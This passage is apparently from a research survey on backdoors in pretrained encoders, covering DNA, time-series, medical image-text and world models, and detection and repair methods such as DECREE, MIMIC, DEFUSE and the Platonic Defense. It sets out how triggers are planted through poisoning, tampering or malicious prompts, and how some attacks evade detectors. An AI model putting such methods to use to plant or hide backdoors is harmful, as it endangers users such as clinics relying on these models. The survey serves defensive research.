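The ratio was about 0.0009 for the TATA box and about 0.004 for each of the two triggers that worked. The model could still have learned the backdoor by using the first block to distinguish the trigger from ordinary uses of the second. To check this, the researchers replaced one block at a time in a clean model's input. Replacing the second block changed the next prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing the first, so the model relied mainly on the second block, which is the common one.

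This fits the idea that rare triggers work best, though the pieces the model processes also need to be rare, not just the trigger as a whole. But three triggers are too few to establish a threshold for $\rho$. The result is also about planting a backdoor, not whether it survives fine-tuning. In BERT, even "the" remained an effective trigger after fine-tuning, but the attacker had tampered with that encoder directly.

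Koilakos and colleagues did not test whether any of these backdoors survive later fine-tuning on clean DNA. They increased the poisoning rate towards the end of training, so little clean training followed that could have weakened the backdoor. They acknowledge that this schedule favours the attacker and that spreading the poison evenly might require more of it.

Their fine-tuning experiments address a different risk, in which the user's own data are poisoned. They applied low-rank adaptation to the released 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model. The trigger worked 12% of the time when 1.7% of the fine-tuning sequences were poisoned, and 76% of the time when 3.4% were. The original model had no backdoor, so these experiments do not test whether a backdoor carries over from pre-training to the adapted model.

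Another experiment did use Evo 2 as a frozen encoder. The researchers trained a classifier on its vectors to predict which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, stop the gene from working. When they reversed the labels for every variant in one region of the gene, the classifier's performance there fell from 0.849 to 0.415, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The encoder was clean and the attack used no trigger, so this was label corruption rather than a backdoor.

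### Time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity use. The closest known counterpart to an encoder attack for time series is BackTransfer. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes BackTransfer as the first backdoor attack on pre-trained time-series classifiers. The attacker adds a triangular wave to some of the training examples and changes their labels, and the backdoor then transfers to downstream tasks.

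BackTransfer appears to concern networks trained on labelled data, because the attacker changes labels. It is therefore more like Gu and colleagues' early experiment with traffic signs than like BadEncoder. It suggests that backdoors in time-series models can survive a change of task, but it is not evidence that backdoors in self-supervised encoders would transfer to downstream tasks.

Xiang and colleagues compare ten backdoor attacks on time series models, including their own. Seven of the attacks are on classifiers and three are on forecasters. Xiang and colleagues describe none of the ten as an attack on a self-supervised encoder. Their comparison is background for a new attack, not a systematic survey, so it remains unclear whether anyone has tested backdoors in a self-supervised foundation model for time series.

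BadTime, an attack on time-series forecasting, illustrates how the usual setting differs from transfer through a pretrained encoder. The user gives both data and model to an outside training service, which plants the backdoor while training the model for its final task. A short disturbance in a few input variables then shifts the forecast of other variables towards a pattern the attacker chose, up to 720 time steps ahead. The attack works when 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and it changes the average error on clean inputs by less than 1%.

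The forecaster has no separate encoder for other users to inherit, but Xiang and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence, which is relevant to adaptation. Of the defences they tried, only fine-tuning on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely. A user of the forecaster would need a large clean dataset to benefit from this defence. Comparable fine-tuning barely weakened some of the backdoors in Sha and colleagues' image classifiers.

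### A tampered model for chest X-rays

Medical images provide a more direct test of self-supervised pre-training. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays. Images with matching captions are scarce in medicine, so MedCLIP also uses unpaired images and reports, matching those with the same diagnostic label.

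For image $i$ with label vector $a_i$ and text $j$ with label vector $b_j$, the target similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{a_i^\top b_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}.$$

If each image and text has a single label, $s_{ij}$ is 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they don't. MedCLIP's training gives more weight to pairs with a higher $s_{ij}$. This increases the amount of usable data but also multiplies the effect of a wrong label. In ordinary CLIP training, a false caption creates one false pair, whereas MedCLIP matches an X-ray that shows pneumonia but is labeled "healthy" with every report of a healthy patient in the batch.

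Jin, Huang and colleagues call this weakness BadMatch. To exploit it, the attacker adds a trigger to a few images and gives them false labels. The researchers combine this attack with BadDist, which adds a loss term that keeps the vectors of clean images in place and pushes those of triggered images away from them. They report that the combined attack succeeds 99% of the time with 0.05% mismatched data and has little effect on clean images.

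The MedCLIP attacker downloads the finished model, continues its training with a custom loss and publishes the result. This is model tampering, whereas Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP poisons only the training data, so the 0.05% is not directly comparable with their poisoning rates. Nor does it show that someone could backdoor MedCLIP just by adding a few mislabelled X-rays to its training set. Jin, Huang and colleagues consider poisoning at the pre-training stage difficult in practice.

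They expect users to apply the published model without labels, as in zero-shot use, or to change only a small part of it, such as a classifier on top. Both are easier tests of whether a backdoor survives than full fine-tuning.

Medical data may also make backdoors harder to recognise. Jin, Huang and colleagues show endoscopy pictures and X-rays that already contain small marks resembling patch triggers, and they note that medical labels are often wrong. A model could in principle learn a false link between such a mark and a diagnosis, forming a backdoor without any attacker, but their examples do not show that this has happened.

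### Backdoors in medical prompts

*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) also attacks medical image-text models, but it inserts the backdoor during adaptation, unlike the MedCLIP attack and the Camelyon17 experiments, where users fine-tuned encoders that already had a backdoor. *BAPLe* starts with clean models and keeps both the image and text encoders frozen. The attacker poses as a company that adapts such models for hospitals. A hospital supplies some labelled images, and the attacker returns a prompt, here a short series of learned vectors placed before each class name.

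The attacker trains the prompt together with the trigger, which combines a small patch with faint noise over the whole image. The noise changes the image's vector, and the prompt changes the vectors of the class names, so that triggered images end up closest to the target class. Because the encoder's weights never change, the attack has to exploit how a clean encoder already responds to the noise, much as an adversarial example does.

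The attack needs little data. In one test, it succeeded more than 90% of the time when 8 of the 288 training images (2.8%) carried the trigger, although the paper gives the poisoning rate as 5%. The table compares BAPLe with a plain patch trigger on three collections of chest X-rays. In both cases, the attacker trained only the prompt and any learnable part of the trigger. BioMedCLIP is a related model trained on a wider range of medical images. All figures are percentages.

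| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe | Success rate, plain patch | Success rate, BAPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2 | 80.5 | 51.0 | 99.4 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 37.3 | 96.5 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5 | 47.2 | 28.4 | 99.1 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3 | 84.1 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 94.2 | 99.8 |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

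Hanif and colleagues made each class the target in turn and averaged the results, so if the COVID task has only two classes, the plain patch's 51% in the first row may represent no effect. But in BioMedCLIP, the plain patch worked almost as well as the learned noise. The backdoors mostly preserved clean accuracy, but on MIMIC the backdoored MedCLIP prompt lowered it by 11 points, which a careful user could notice.

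The successor study, *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a backdoored prompt still works when a user pairs it with another model. The prompt and the noise from one medical model were applied unchanged to another, using the same four models and six datasets as the original study, including images of tissue samples. The backdoor transferred in some cases, but an attack that transferred from one model to another did not necessarily transfer in the opposite direction, and the results also depended on the dataset.

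"Transfer" means something different here than in the experiments on encoders. Both image encoders are clean, and the user receives the backdoor by installing the attacker's prompt, for example from a public repository. No backdoor passes from pre-training to a system that someone built with clean data.

The backdoor is also easier to repair because it is in the prompt. Khan and colleagues propose DePLe, which uses a small set of clean labelled images to train a new prompt that gives correct answers and differs from the suspect one. DePLe reduced the attack's success more consistently than four simple image filters and largely preserved clean accuracy. A user with a tampered encoder could not rely on this remedy, because a new prompt would not change the weights that hold the backdoor.

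## Detecting and removing a backdoor in an encoder

A user who suspects the encoder itself can inspect it, try to repair it, or check each image before relying on its vector. Most older tools for these jobs were designed for finished classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches through a model's classes, and many repair methods need labelled images. An encoder has no classes, and its user may have neither labels nor the provider's training data.

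Scanning a classifier built on the encoder is a poor substitute for scanning the encoder itself, as Neural Cleanse's results on classifiers without the target class showed. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in a second scanner, ABS, which flags classifiers that score above 0.88. The house-number classifier scored 1.00, but the two that lacked the target class scored only 0.44 and 0.36.

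MNTD can examine encoders directly, but it has to learn from many example models, and creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning can take 48 hours. At that rate, training the 2,048 in MNTD's original recipe one after another would take about 11 years.

### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to detect backdoors in encoders. It relies on a side effect of BadEncoder, whose trigger makes the encoder produce almost the same vector for unrelated photographs. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect. The user needs the encoder and some unlabelled images, but doesn't have to know the downstream task or the attacker's target.

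The search starts from a random pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose entries between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The altered image is

$$T(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,t.$$

DECREE applies the same mask and pattern to a batch of $N$ images and adjusts both to solve

$$\min_{m,\,t} \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(T(x_p)),\, f(T(x_q))\big) > 0.99.$$

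Here $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries, so the search minimizes the size of the alteration needed to make the vectors nearly identical. DECREE then divides that size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. For encoders with a white-square backdoor, the patterns found had an average size of 114, which gives 0.037. The real trigger covered 300 values, so the encoders had apparently learned to respond to only part of it.

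Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 ResNet encoders trained on CIFAR10, ImageNet or CLIP's image-caption pairs. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders trained on poisoned captions. Feng and colleagues suggest that many different captions for one target spread the triggered vectors out more than a single reference image does.

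The search can use images from a different dataset from the one used to train the encoder. Photographs from STL10 worked for encoders trained on CIFAR10, and in one test 50 images gave nearly the same result as 1,000. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds. The two classifier scanners took 2 to 10 minutes, after about an hour spent training the classifier.

These detection rates apply to strong backdoors with a patch trigger. Feng and colleagues included a BadEncoder-style encoder only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Some triggers also gave values closer to the threshold than others. Green and purple squares gave values of about 0.08, twice that of the white square.

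Three poisoning attacks were a harder test for DECREE. It detected CorruptEncoder, again with a value of about 0.08, but missed Saha and colleagues' patch attack and CTRL, both at about 0.23. The patch attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in this test, so there was little to detect. Missing CTRL is more serious, because its faint pattern covers the whole image and a search for a small mask is unlikely to recover it. Feng and colleagues also tried to plant two other image-wide triggers with BadEncoder's method, and neither worked, although CTRL and BadVision both use image-wide triggers successfully.

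SSL-Cleanse, a 2024 method by Zheng, Xue and colleagues, replaces the missing classes with artificial ones. According to *DEFUSE*, it clusters the encoder's vectors, treats each cluster as a class and then applies the kind of detector developed for classifiers. This removes the need for labels, but the result presumably depends on the images used for clustering. If none of them resembles the attacker's target, the target may have no cluster, and the scan could miss the backdoor, as it could on a classifier without the target class.

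### Training a clean copy

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Using it to remove a backdoor relies on the trigger never appearing in the user's clean images, so that the student sees only the teacher's normal behaviour. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, show that the student can still acquire the backdoor. In one of their tests, a student that started from random weights and learned mainly by copying the teacher's vectors on clean images had an attack success rate of 69%. They think copying the complete vectors also copies part of the backdoor.

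Their own method, MIMIC, tries to make the student copy the useful parts more selectively. The user needs the suspect encoder and clean, unlabelled images equal to about 4% of its pre-training data, or 2,000 images for CIFAR10. MIMIC first estimates how much each layer's output reveals about the encoder's final vector. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Z)$ the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. Layers with higher values get more weight in the next step.

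MIMIC then trains a randomly initialized student on three losses. One matches the student's final vectors to the teacher's, and another is the ordinary contrastive loss. The third compares where in the image the two networks respond most strongly at each layer, using the layer weights from the first step.

Han and colleagues support the weighting with a proof that mutual information never decreases from one layer to the next. But this holds for any network in which each layer depends only on the one before, with or without a backdoor, so the proof can't by itself show where the harmless knowledge is. They also measured almost no mutual information for triggered images, probably because the trigger gives every image nearly the same vector, and a vector that hardly varies can't carry much information.

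They tested MIMIC on ResNet-18 encoders with two backdoors, one from BadEncoder and one from Saha and colleagues' poisoning attack. To strengthen the poisoning attack, they let it use more than half the images of the downstream target class. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent, averaged over six pairs of pre-training dataset and downstream task.

| Repair | BadEncoder | Poisoned images |
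|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 / 97.7 | 72.9 / 50.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.2 / 17.5 | 70.4 / 16.9 |
| NAD (distillation from a fine-tuned teacher) | 71.5 / 18.7 | 70.8 / 17.3 |
| MEDIC (cloning into a new network) | 65.8 / 14.0 | 66.3 / 10.6 |
| Unlearning the trigger that DECREE finds | 68.7 / 78.1 | 65.9 / 14.7 |
| MIMIC | 76.8 / 8.1 | 74.5 / 9.8 |

MIMIC had the lowest average success rate and the highest average accuracy, but its advantage in removing the BadEncoder backdoor is smaller than it looks. Jia and colleagues found that the same kind of trigger reaches the target class 18% of the time with a clean encoder, averaged over six baselines. If Han and colleagues used the same target classes, plain fine-tuning had already reduced the average success rate to that level. Fine-tuning was less effective on some tasks, such as STL10, where the success rate was 17.7% and the baseline is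 about 10%.

MIMIC's clearer benefit is that it preserved accuracy better on average. But with BadEncoder, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on four of the six tasks and rose by about 7 points on the two house-number tasks.

A pattern can show that an encoder has a backdoor without being close enough to the real trigger for the encoder to unlearn it, so DECREE's poor result in the table is not a failure of detection.

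A user who isn't sure whether an encoder is backdoored also needs to know how MIMIC affects a clean one. Han and colleagues report that repairing clean encoders lowered accuracy modestly on two of three tasks and raised it on the third. But the three accuracies after repair match those for repaired backdoored encoders to two decimal places, and separate training runs would be unlikely to produce such a match. The figures are therefore weak evidence that MIMIC is safe to use as a precaution.

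MIMIC lowered the attack success rate even when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. It worked less well on networks trained with labels, where it removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 6 points. All the encoders were small and trained on small images, and training a new network from 4% of the data may be much harder at the scale of CLIP.

### Drawing the image again from its vector

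A user can also leave the encoder as it is and look for triggered images, as BackdoorIDS, DeDe and *DEFUSE* do. DeDe and *DEFUSE* try to reconstruct an image from the suspect encoder's output. If a trigger makes a photograph of a dog produce the vector of a banana, the reconstruction should not match the photograph.

DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct an image from the suspect encoder's vector and information from a masked autoencoder, because the vector alone holds too little detail to reproduce the image accurately. It then compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel and treats a large error as a sign of a trigger.

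*DEFUSE* argues that this help also weakens the detector, because the decoder can rebuild the image while relying little on the suspect vector. In a test on small traffic-sign images, a trigger 4 pixels wide left so much of the image intact that the reconstruction closely resembled the original, yet the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

*DEFUSE* therefore looks for a match in content, not in pixels. The user needs the suspect encoder's vectors, a public image generator, a trusted reference encoder and a large set of clean images. In the experiments, the generator was Stable Diffusion XL, the reference was DINOv2, and the clean images came from 900 ImageNet classes. The researchers fine-tuned parts of the generator to draw an image from the suspect encoder's vector. If $G$ is the generator, $f$ the suspect encoder and $\phi$ the reference encoder, an image's score is

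$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big).$$

The detector flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. If the original image shows a dog, a redrawn dog in a different pose may still score well, but a redrawn banana should not.

The researchers tested seven attacks on a SimSiam ResNet-18 or on CLIP and also reran DeDe. They report recall, the share of triggered images caught, and precision, the share of flagged images that carried a trigger. The detectors that failed scored close to 0.5 on a measure where random guessing would score the share of test images that are triggered, which suggests that half the test images were triggered. If so, recall and precision can be used to calculate how many clean images each detector flagged. All figures are percentages.

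| Attack | DeDe, triggered images caught | DeDe, clean images flagged | DEFUSE, triggered images caught | DEFUSE, clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 71 | 67 | 85 | 20 |
| CTRL | 96 | 94 | 76 | 23 |
| BLTO | 51 | 47 | 87 | 20 |
| Poisoned captions (CLIP) | 85 | 69 | 98 | 8 |
| BadEncoder | 69 | 44 | 93 | 17 |
| DRUPE | 38 | 13 | 80 | 14 |
| BadCLIP | 80 | 75 | 92 | 19 |

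DeDe barely separated triggered images from clean ones in four of the seven tests. A competing group ran these tests on images 224 pixels wide, while DeDe's developers had used images 64 pixels wide. *DEFUSE* attributes the poor performance to this difference.

*DEFUSE* did much better but would still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 images carried BadEncoder's trigger, the detector would catch 93 of them at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 17,400 clean images. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

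False alarms also varied on other kinds of images. Without further training of the generator, the detector flagged 17% of the clean chest X-rays, 8% of the clean skin-lesion images, and 2% and 10% of the clean images in two aerial collections. It caught 80% to 97% of the triggered images, which is encouraging for a generator fine-tuned on everyday photographs, but 17% is too many clean X-rays for a clinic to set aside.

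A provider could also use the method to clean a training set before training an encoder. In a test of this use, 1% of the images were poisoned and each method could discard at most 10% of the data. *DEFUSE* removed 93% of the poisoned image-caption pairs in the attack on captions, and the backdoor then never worked. It found only 39% of BadEncoder's triggered images, and that attack still succeeded 88% of the time. It found 73% of BadCLIP's, and that attack still succeeded 73% of the time. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised detection to at least 99.8% and cut the success rates to 0.1% or less. Much of the protection therefore depends on having those images.

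### Comparing the suspect with trusted encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's vector with those from other encoders, which avoids the need to draw an image. It builds on the Platonic representation hypothesis that models trained separately on large amounts of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Two encoders' vectors may differ in length and in the meaning of each number, but both encoders should place a photograph of a beagle near other beagles.

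Chen, Dong and colleagues compared which images different encoders place close together. The groupings were substantially similar across models trained by contrastive learning, masked modelling and other methods, but almost no similarity appeared across untrained versions of the same networks. The similarity therefore comes from training rather than network design. If a suspect encoder groups clean images as other encoders do but places one image very differently, this suggests that a trigger in that image has affected the encoder.

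The user needs the suspect encoder's output vectors but not its weights, and also needs trusted reference encoders and clean, unlabelled images. The main tests used two references, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and a subset of ImageNet. A small network learns to tell whether the suspect's vector and the reference vectors come from the same image. During training, it receives matched vectors as positive examples and vectors from different images as negative ones. With $K$ references, it computes

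$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sim}(h_s, h_k) + \beta,$$

where $h_s$ and $h_k$ are processed versions of the suspect's vector and the $k$-th reference vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. A high energy $E$ means disagreement. A second version of the network learns to restore vectors to which the researchers have added noise, with the reference vectors as a guide. At use, it replaces a suspect vector with one that fits the references.

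Across seven attacks on a DINO encoder, a linear classifier without the defence recognised on average 0.6% of the triggered images correctly, and the attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time. With the repaired vectors, those averages were 66.5% and 3.4%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 77%. Noisy alignment was the hardest attack to stop and still succeeded 18% of the time. For two attacks on CLIP, the defence lowered the success rate to zero and restored accuracy on triggered images to 54.8%. On similar attacks, *DEFUSE* restored accuracy to only 22% and 28% when it was used to replace images instead of just flagging them.

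The Platonic defence was less of an advance in detection. Chen, Dong and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one. The defence averaged 0.94 for the seven attacks on DINO, while an older method, Decomp, reached 0.99. On CLIP, the Platonic defence scored 0.95 and Decomp 0.72. AUROC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so a user can't work out from it how many clean images the detector would flag in practice.

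### When the encoders would not disagree, or would disagree too often

Chen, Dong and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. For an ideal energy function, with $Z_s$ the suspect's vector and $Z_r$ the reference vectors,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E] \ge I(Z_s; Z_r).$$

The gap between matched and mismatched vectors grows with the amount of information the encoders share. But the mismatched vectors here come from two images chosen at random, while an attacker chooses the backdoor's target deliberately. If the trigger makes the suspect encoder represent a wolf as a husky, its vector may still fit the references fairly well, even though the label is wrong.

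The references must also be free of the same backdoor. To test this, Chen, Dong and colleagues used four references and let the attacker corrupt some of them.

| Corrupted references | Correct on triggered images (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0 |
| One, other than SigLIP2 | 58.9–59.9 | 0 |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8 | 0–0.5 |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 4.1–7.3 | 46.2–78.2 |
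| Three, without SigLIP2 | 34.3 | 3.9 |
| Three, including SigLIP2 | 0.3–0.4 | 67.9–96.0 |
| All four | 0 | 100 |

The defence relies so heavily on SigLIP2 that corrupting this one encoder raises attack success more than corrupting the other three references together, so it clearly does not take a simple vote among them. An attacker might not have to tamper with the references one by one. Providers often collect training images from the same public web, so the same poisoned images could reach several separately trained encoders. None of the tests covers this case.

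Some triggers, such as BLTO's, also work partly as adversarial patterns, so they affect clean encoders too. If such a trigger shifts the reference encoders' outputs in the same direction as the suspect encoder's, the outputs disagree less and the backdoor is harder to detect by comparing them.

The opposite failure occurs when the encoders disagree on clean images. The tests used ImageNet photographs, which DINOv2 and SigLIP2 represent well. An encoder for microscope slides may pick up differences that general encoders miss, and the defence might then flag ordinary slides or replace good vectors with worse ones. This limits the defence's practical value. A user with two trusted encoders that represent the images well could use one of them instead, so the defence is most needed when the suspect encoder is better than the references, and agreement is least certain in that case.

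### Results on attacks outside the design

Detectors generally score lower on attacks designed to evade them. If researchers chose their method or settings to suit the older attacks in their test, the detection rate is also weak evidence of how well the detector will work on new ones.

This concern applies most to DECREE. Feng and colleagues derived it from the tight cluster that BadEncoder creates, and most of the backdoored encoders in their main test had BadEncoder's backdoor. DECREE's result of 330 out of 333 is good evidence that it detects strong patch backdoors of that kind. Only the three poisoning attacks fairly test how far it generalises, and it detected one of them.

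*DEFUSE* also found that DECREE detected only 0.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images. This does not contradict the original result, because Feng and colleagues used DECREE to judge whole encoders, whereas *DEFUSE* scored individual images. The BadEncoder attack in *DEFUSE* also succeeded 84% of the time, below the 99% that Feng and colleagues required.

MIMIC's tests include two quite different ways of planting a backdoor, but both used the same white square as the trigger. Han and colleagues also examined how the loss weights affected the attack success rate, which a user can't measure without knowing the trigger. It is therefore uncertain how well the same settings would work on an unfamiliar backdoor.

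The two newest defences have better evidence on this point, because neither needs triggered images for training. *DEFUSE* did compare ways of measuring similarity on three of the seven attacks, and DINOv2 did best on all three. But the detector still caught 80% to 92% of the triggered images from the other four attacks, including DRUPE, which spreads out its triggered vectors to avoid detection.

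Chen, Dong and colleagues likewise used two attacks, noisy alignment and the poisoned-caption attack, when they compared training methods and solver settings. The results on the other seven attacks are closer to a test on unfamiliar attacks, but six of those seven were tested on a single DINO encoder. Noisy alignment remained the most successful attack on DINO, so any tuning on it did not make the defence look better than it was.

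The Platonic defence and *DEFUSE* share several authors, including the lead author, who also led the work on noisy alignment. Both rely on DINOv2 as a trusted encoder and on ImageNet photographs. Their good results are therefore not independent confirmation of each other, and a weakness in DINOv2 could affect both.

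## Which models, tasks and scales have been tested

Researchers have attacked many kinds of encoder, but often under only one or two of the conditions that matter for transfer. For example, nobody appears to have tested whether poisoned images could plant a backdoor in DINOv2 during pre-training, although the two newest defences treat it as a trusted encoder.

### Coverage by encoder and adaptation method

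The table shows which combinations researchers have tested, whether or not the backdoor survived. "Tested once" means only one study described so far covers the combination. "No study found" means searches of the preprint server arXiv up to October 2026 found no study of the combination. A dash means no study described so far covers the combination, but these cases were not searched for separately, so relevant studies may exist. "n/a" means users normally have to train something before they can use the encoder.

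| Encoder family | Used as released | Frozen, with new parts trained on top | Partial or low-rank training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive image encoders (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam) | n/a | Tested | – | Tested |
| Masked image encoders (MAE, CAE) | n/a | Tested once | – | Tested once |
| DINO and DINOv2 | n/a | Tested once | – | Tested once |
| I-JEPA and V-JEPA | n/a | No study found | No study found | No study found |
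| Other video encoders | n/a | – | – | – |
| CLIP and its medical versions | Tested | Tested | – | Tested |
| Vision encoders inside vision-language and robot models | Tested once | Tested once | Tested once | Tested once |
| Speech encoders (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM) | n/a | Tested | Tested once | Tested |
| Graph encoders | n/a | Tested once | – | – |
| DNA models | Tested once | – | – | – |
| Time-series encoders | n/a | – | – | – |

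The table does not separate tampering with an encoder from poisoning its pre-training data. The hardest case for an attacker is poisoned pre-training data followed by full fine-tuning, which has been tested only on contrastive, masked and image-text encoders. For CLIP, Bansal and colleagues found that the backdoor disappeared when they fine-tuned the image encoder on as few as 5,000 labelled photographs, but that classifier was only 12% accurate and may have barely recognised the target class. The attack also failed with 50,000 photographs, which is more convincing because accuracy was about 41%.

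A dash marks an untested combination, which is not evidence for or against transfer. BadEncoder's failure in object detection, the speech backdoor that could not produce the attacker's sentence through a new connector, and the digit backdoor that worked on house numbers but not on handwriting are experimental results, so they are evidence against transfer under those conditions.

### DINO encoders and poisoned pre-training data

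DINO trains a network to give one crop of an image the same output that a slowly changing copy of the network gives another crop. This resembles BYOL, the method most affected by Saha and colleagues' poisoned images, so there is no obvious reason to expect DINO to be immune. Chen, Gui and colleagues name DINOv2 as an example of a model trained on web-scale data, which often isn't manually reviewed, but they poisoned only encoders trained with MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam or SimCLR, and the image-text models CLIP and SigLIP. As of October 2026, three arXiv searches had found no study of an outsider poisoning the images used to pre-train a DINO-family encoder.

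The nearest evidence comes from seven attacks on a DINO encoder that Chen, Dong and colleagues used to test their defence. The attacker tampers with the encoder by controlling its pre-training, then releases it. These attacks succeeded almost every time, far more often than attacks that only poison images usually do. Jin and colleagues also tampered with an encoder, planting a backdoor in DINOv2 after pre-training. The backdoor partly survived full fine-tuning.

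Other poisoning studies use much the same small set-ups. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and traffic signs. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) considers an attacker who has no labels and must group images by similarity to choose which to poison. It adds Barlow Twins as a training method, but again uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Shared set-ups make attacks easier to compare, but these provide little evidence about large vision transformers.

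### Joint-embedding predictive models

*From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, as models that predict the vector of a hidden part of the input from the visible part. One encoder $f$ processes the visible part, a second encoder $\bar f$ processes the hidden part, and a predictor $p$ connects them. A simple version of the loss is

$$\lVert p(f(x_{\text{visible}})) - \bar f(x_{\text{hidden}})\rVert^2.$$

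This loss does not directly update $\bar f$ during training, which helps prevent both encoders from mapping every input to the same vector. I-JEPA applies the idea to images and V-JEPA to video. *Human-JEPA* (2026) also lists versions for point clouds, laser scans and audio.

Two arXiv searches found no backdoor attack on I-JEPA or V-JEPA by October 2026, and it is hard to predict whether one would work. Most poisoning attacks on contrastive encoders exploit training that matches two altered copies of an image, and JEPAs are not trained that way. But if a poisoned photograph shows a trigger in the visible part and a dog in the hidden part, the model can lower its loss by learning to predict a dog from the trigger. CorruptEncoder creates almost the same situation when one crop contains the trigger and the other contains the object.

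In the closest existing experiment, *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tampered with LeWorldModel and left its planner unchanged. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents the model as a JEPA trained from pixels. It is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. The planner samples many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and concentrates its next samples around the best ones. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence.

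Part of their attack resembles BadEncoder. If $e$ is the encoder, $o$ a camera image, $T(o)$ the same image with the trigger and $z^*$ a vector the attacker chose, one term of the loss is

$$L_{\text{enc}} = \lVert e(T(o)) - z^*\rVert^2.$$

This controls where planning starts but not which action the planner will choose. The attacker therefore also runs a simplified planner while tampering with the model, and trains the model until that planner picks the attacker's action. The table shows results from four simulated tasks. The last column measures how closely the action's direction matches the one the attacker wants, where 1 is a perfect match.

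| Task | Success without the trigger, original → tampered model (%) | Success with the trigger (%) | Cosine similarity to the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 81 → 78 | 11 | 0.95 |
| Moving between rooms | 88 → 87 | 29 | 0.89 |
| Pushing an object | 90 → 82 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Handling a cube | 72 → 67 | 25 | 0.69 |

The same trigger gave a similarity of about zero with a clean model, so the backdoor explains the effect. When Riaño and colleagues removed the planner term in the arm task, the similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Mapping triggered images to a chosen vector is enough to fool many classifiers, but it was not enough to control the planner in this task.

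The planner used the tampered model as released, much as in zero-shot use of CLIP. A second experiment tests transfer better. It used DreamerV3, a world model that is not a JEPA and learns partly by reconstructing its input images. The user keeps the world model and trains a new controller on its predictions, using only clean data. The attacker chooses $z^*$ from vectors that ordinary images also produce, then changes the model so that all actions except the attacker's appear to lead from $z^*$ to a bad outcome. The new controller therefore learns on its own to choose the attacker's action at $z^*$, and takes that action when the trigger later produces $z^*$.

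In a simulated walking task, the controller's score fell from 961 to 42 when the trigger was present, and all six joints followed the action the attacker had chosen. When the user trained the same simulated body to run, the trigger still cut the score from 445 to 40, but only four of the six joints followed the chosen action. The attacker must know whether the user will use planning or train a controller, because the two uses need different attacks.

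Riaño and colleagues report that moderate fine-tuning on clean data did not reduce the damage the trigger caused, while more aggressive training removed it but made the controller much worse. They present V-JEPA and other large models as a reason to worry, but they attacked much smaller systems.

### Effects beyond a wrong label

Attacks on world models cause a system to act, as do some attacks on vision-language and robot models. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that a trigger can corrupt a model's predictions of the future before any visible output changes. A model could then look accurate on average but still fail in the few situations where safety depends on its predictions.

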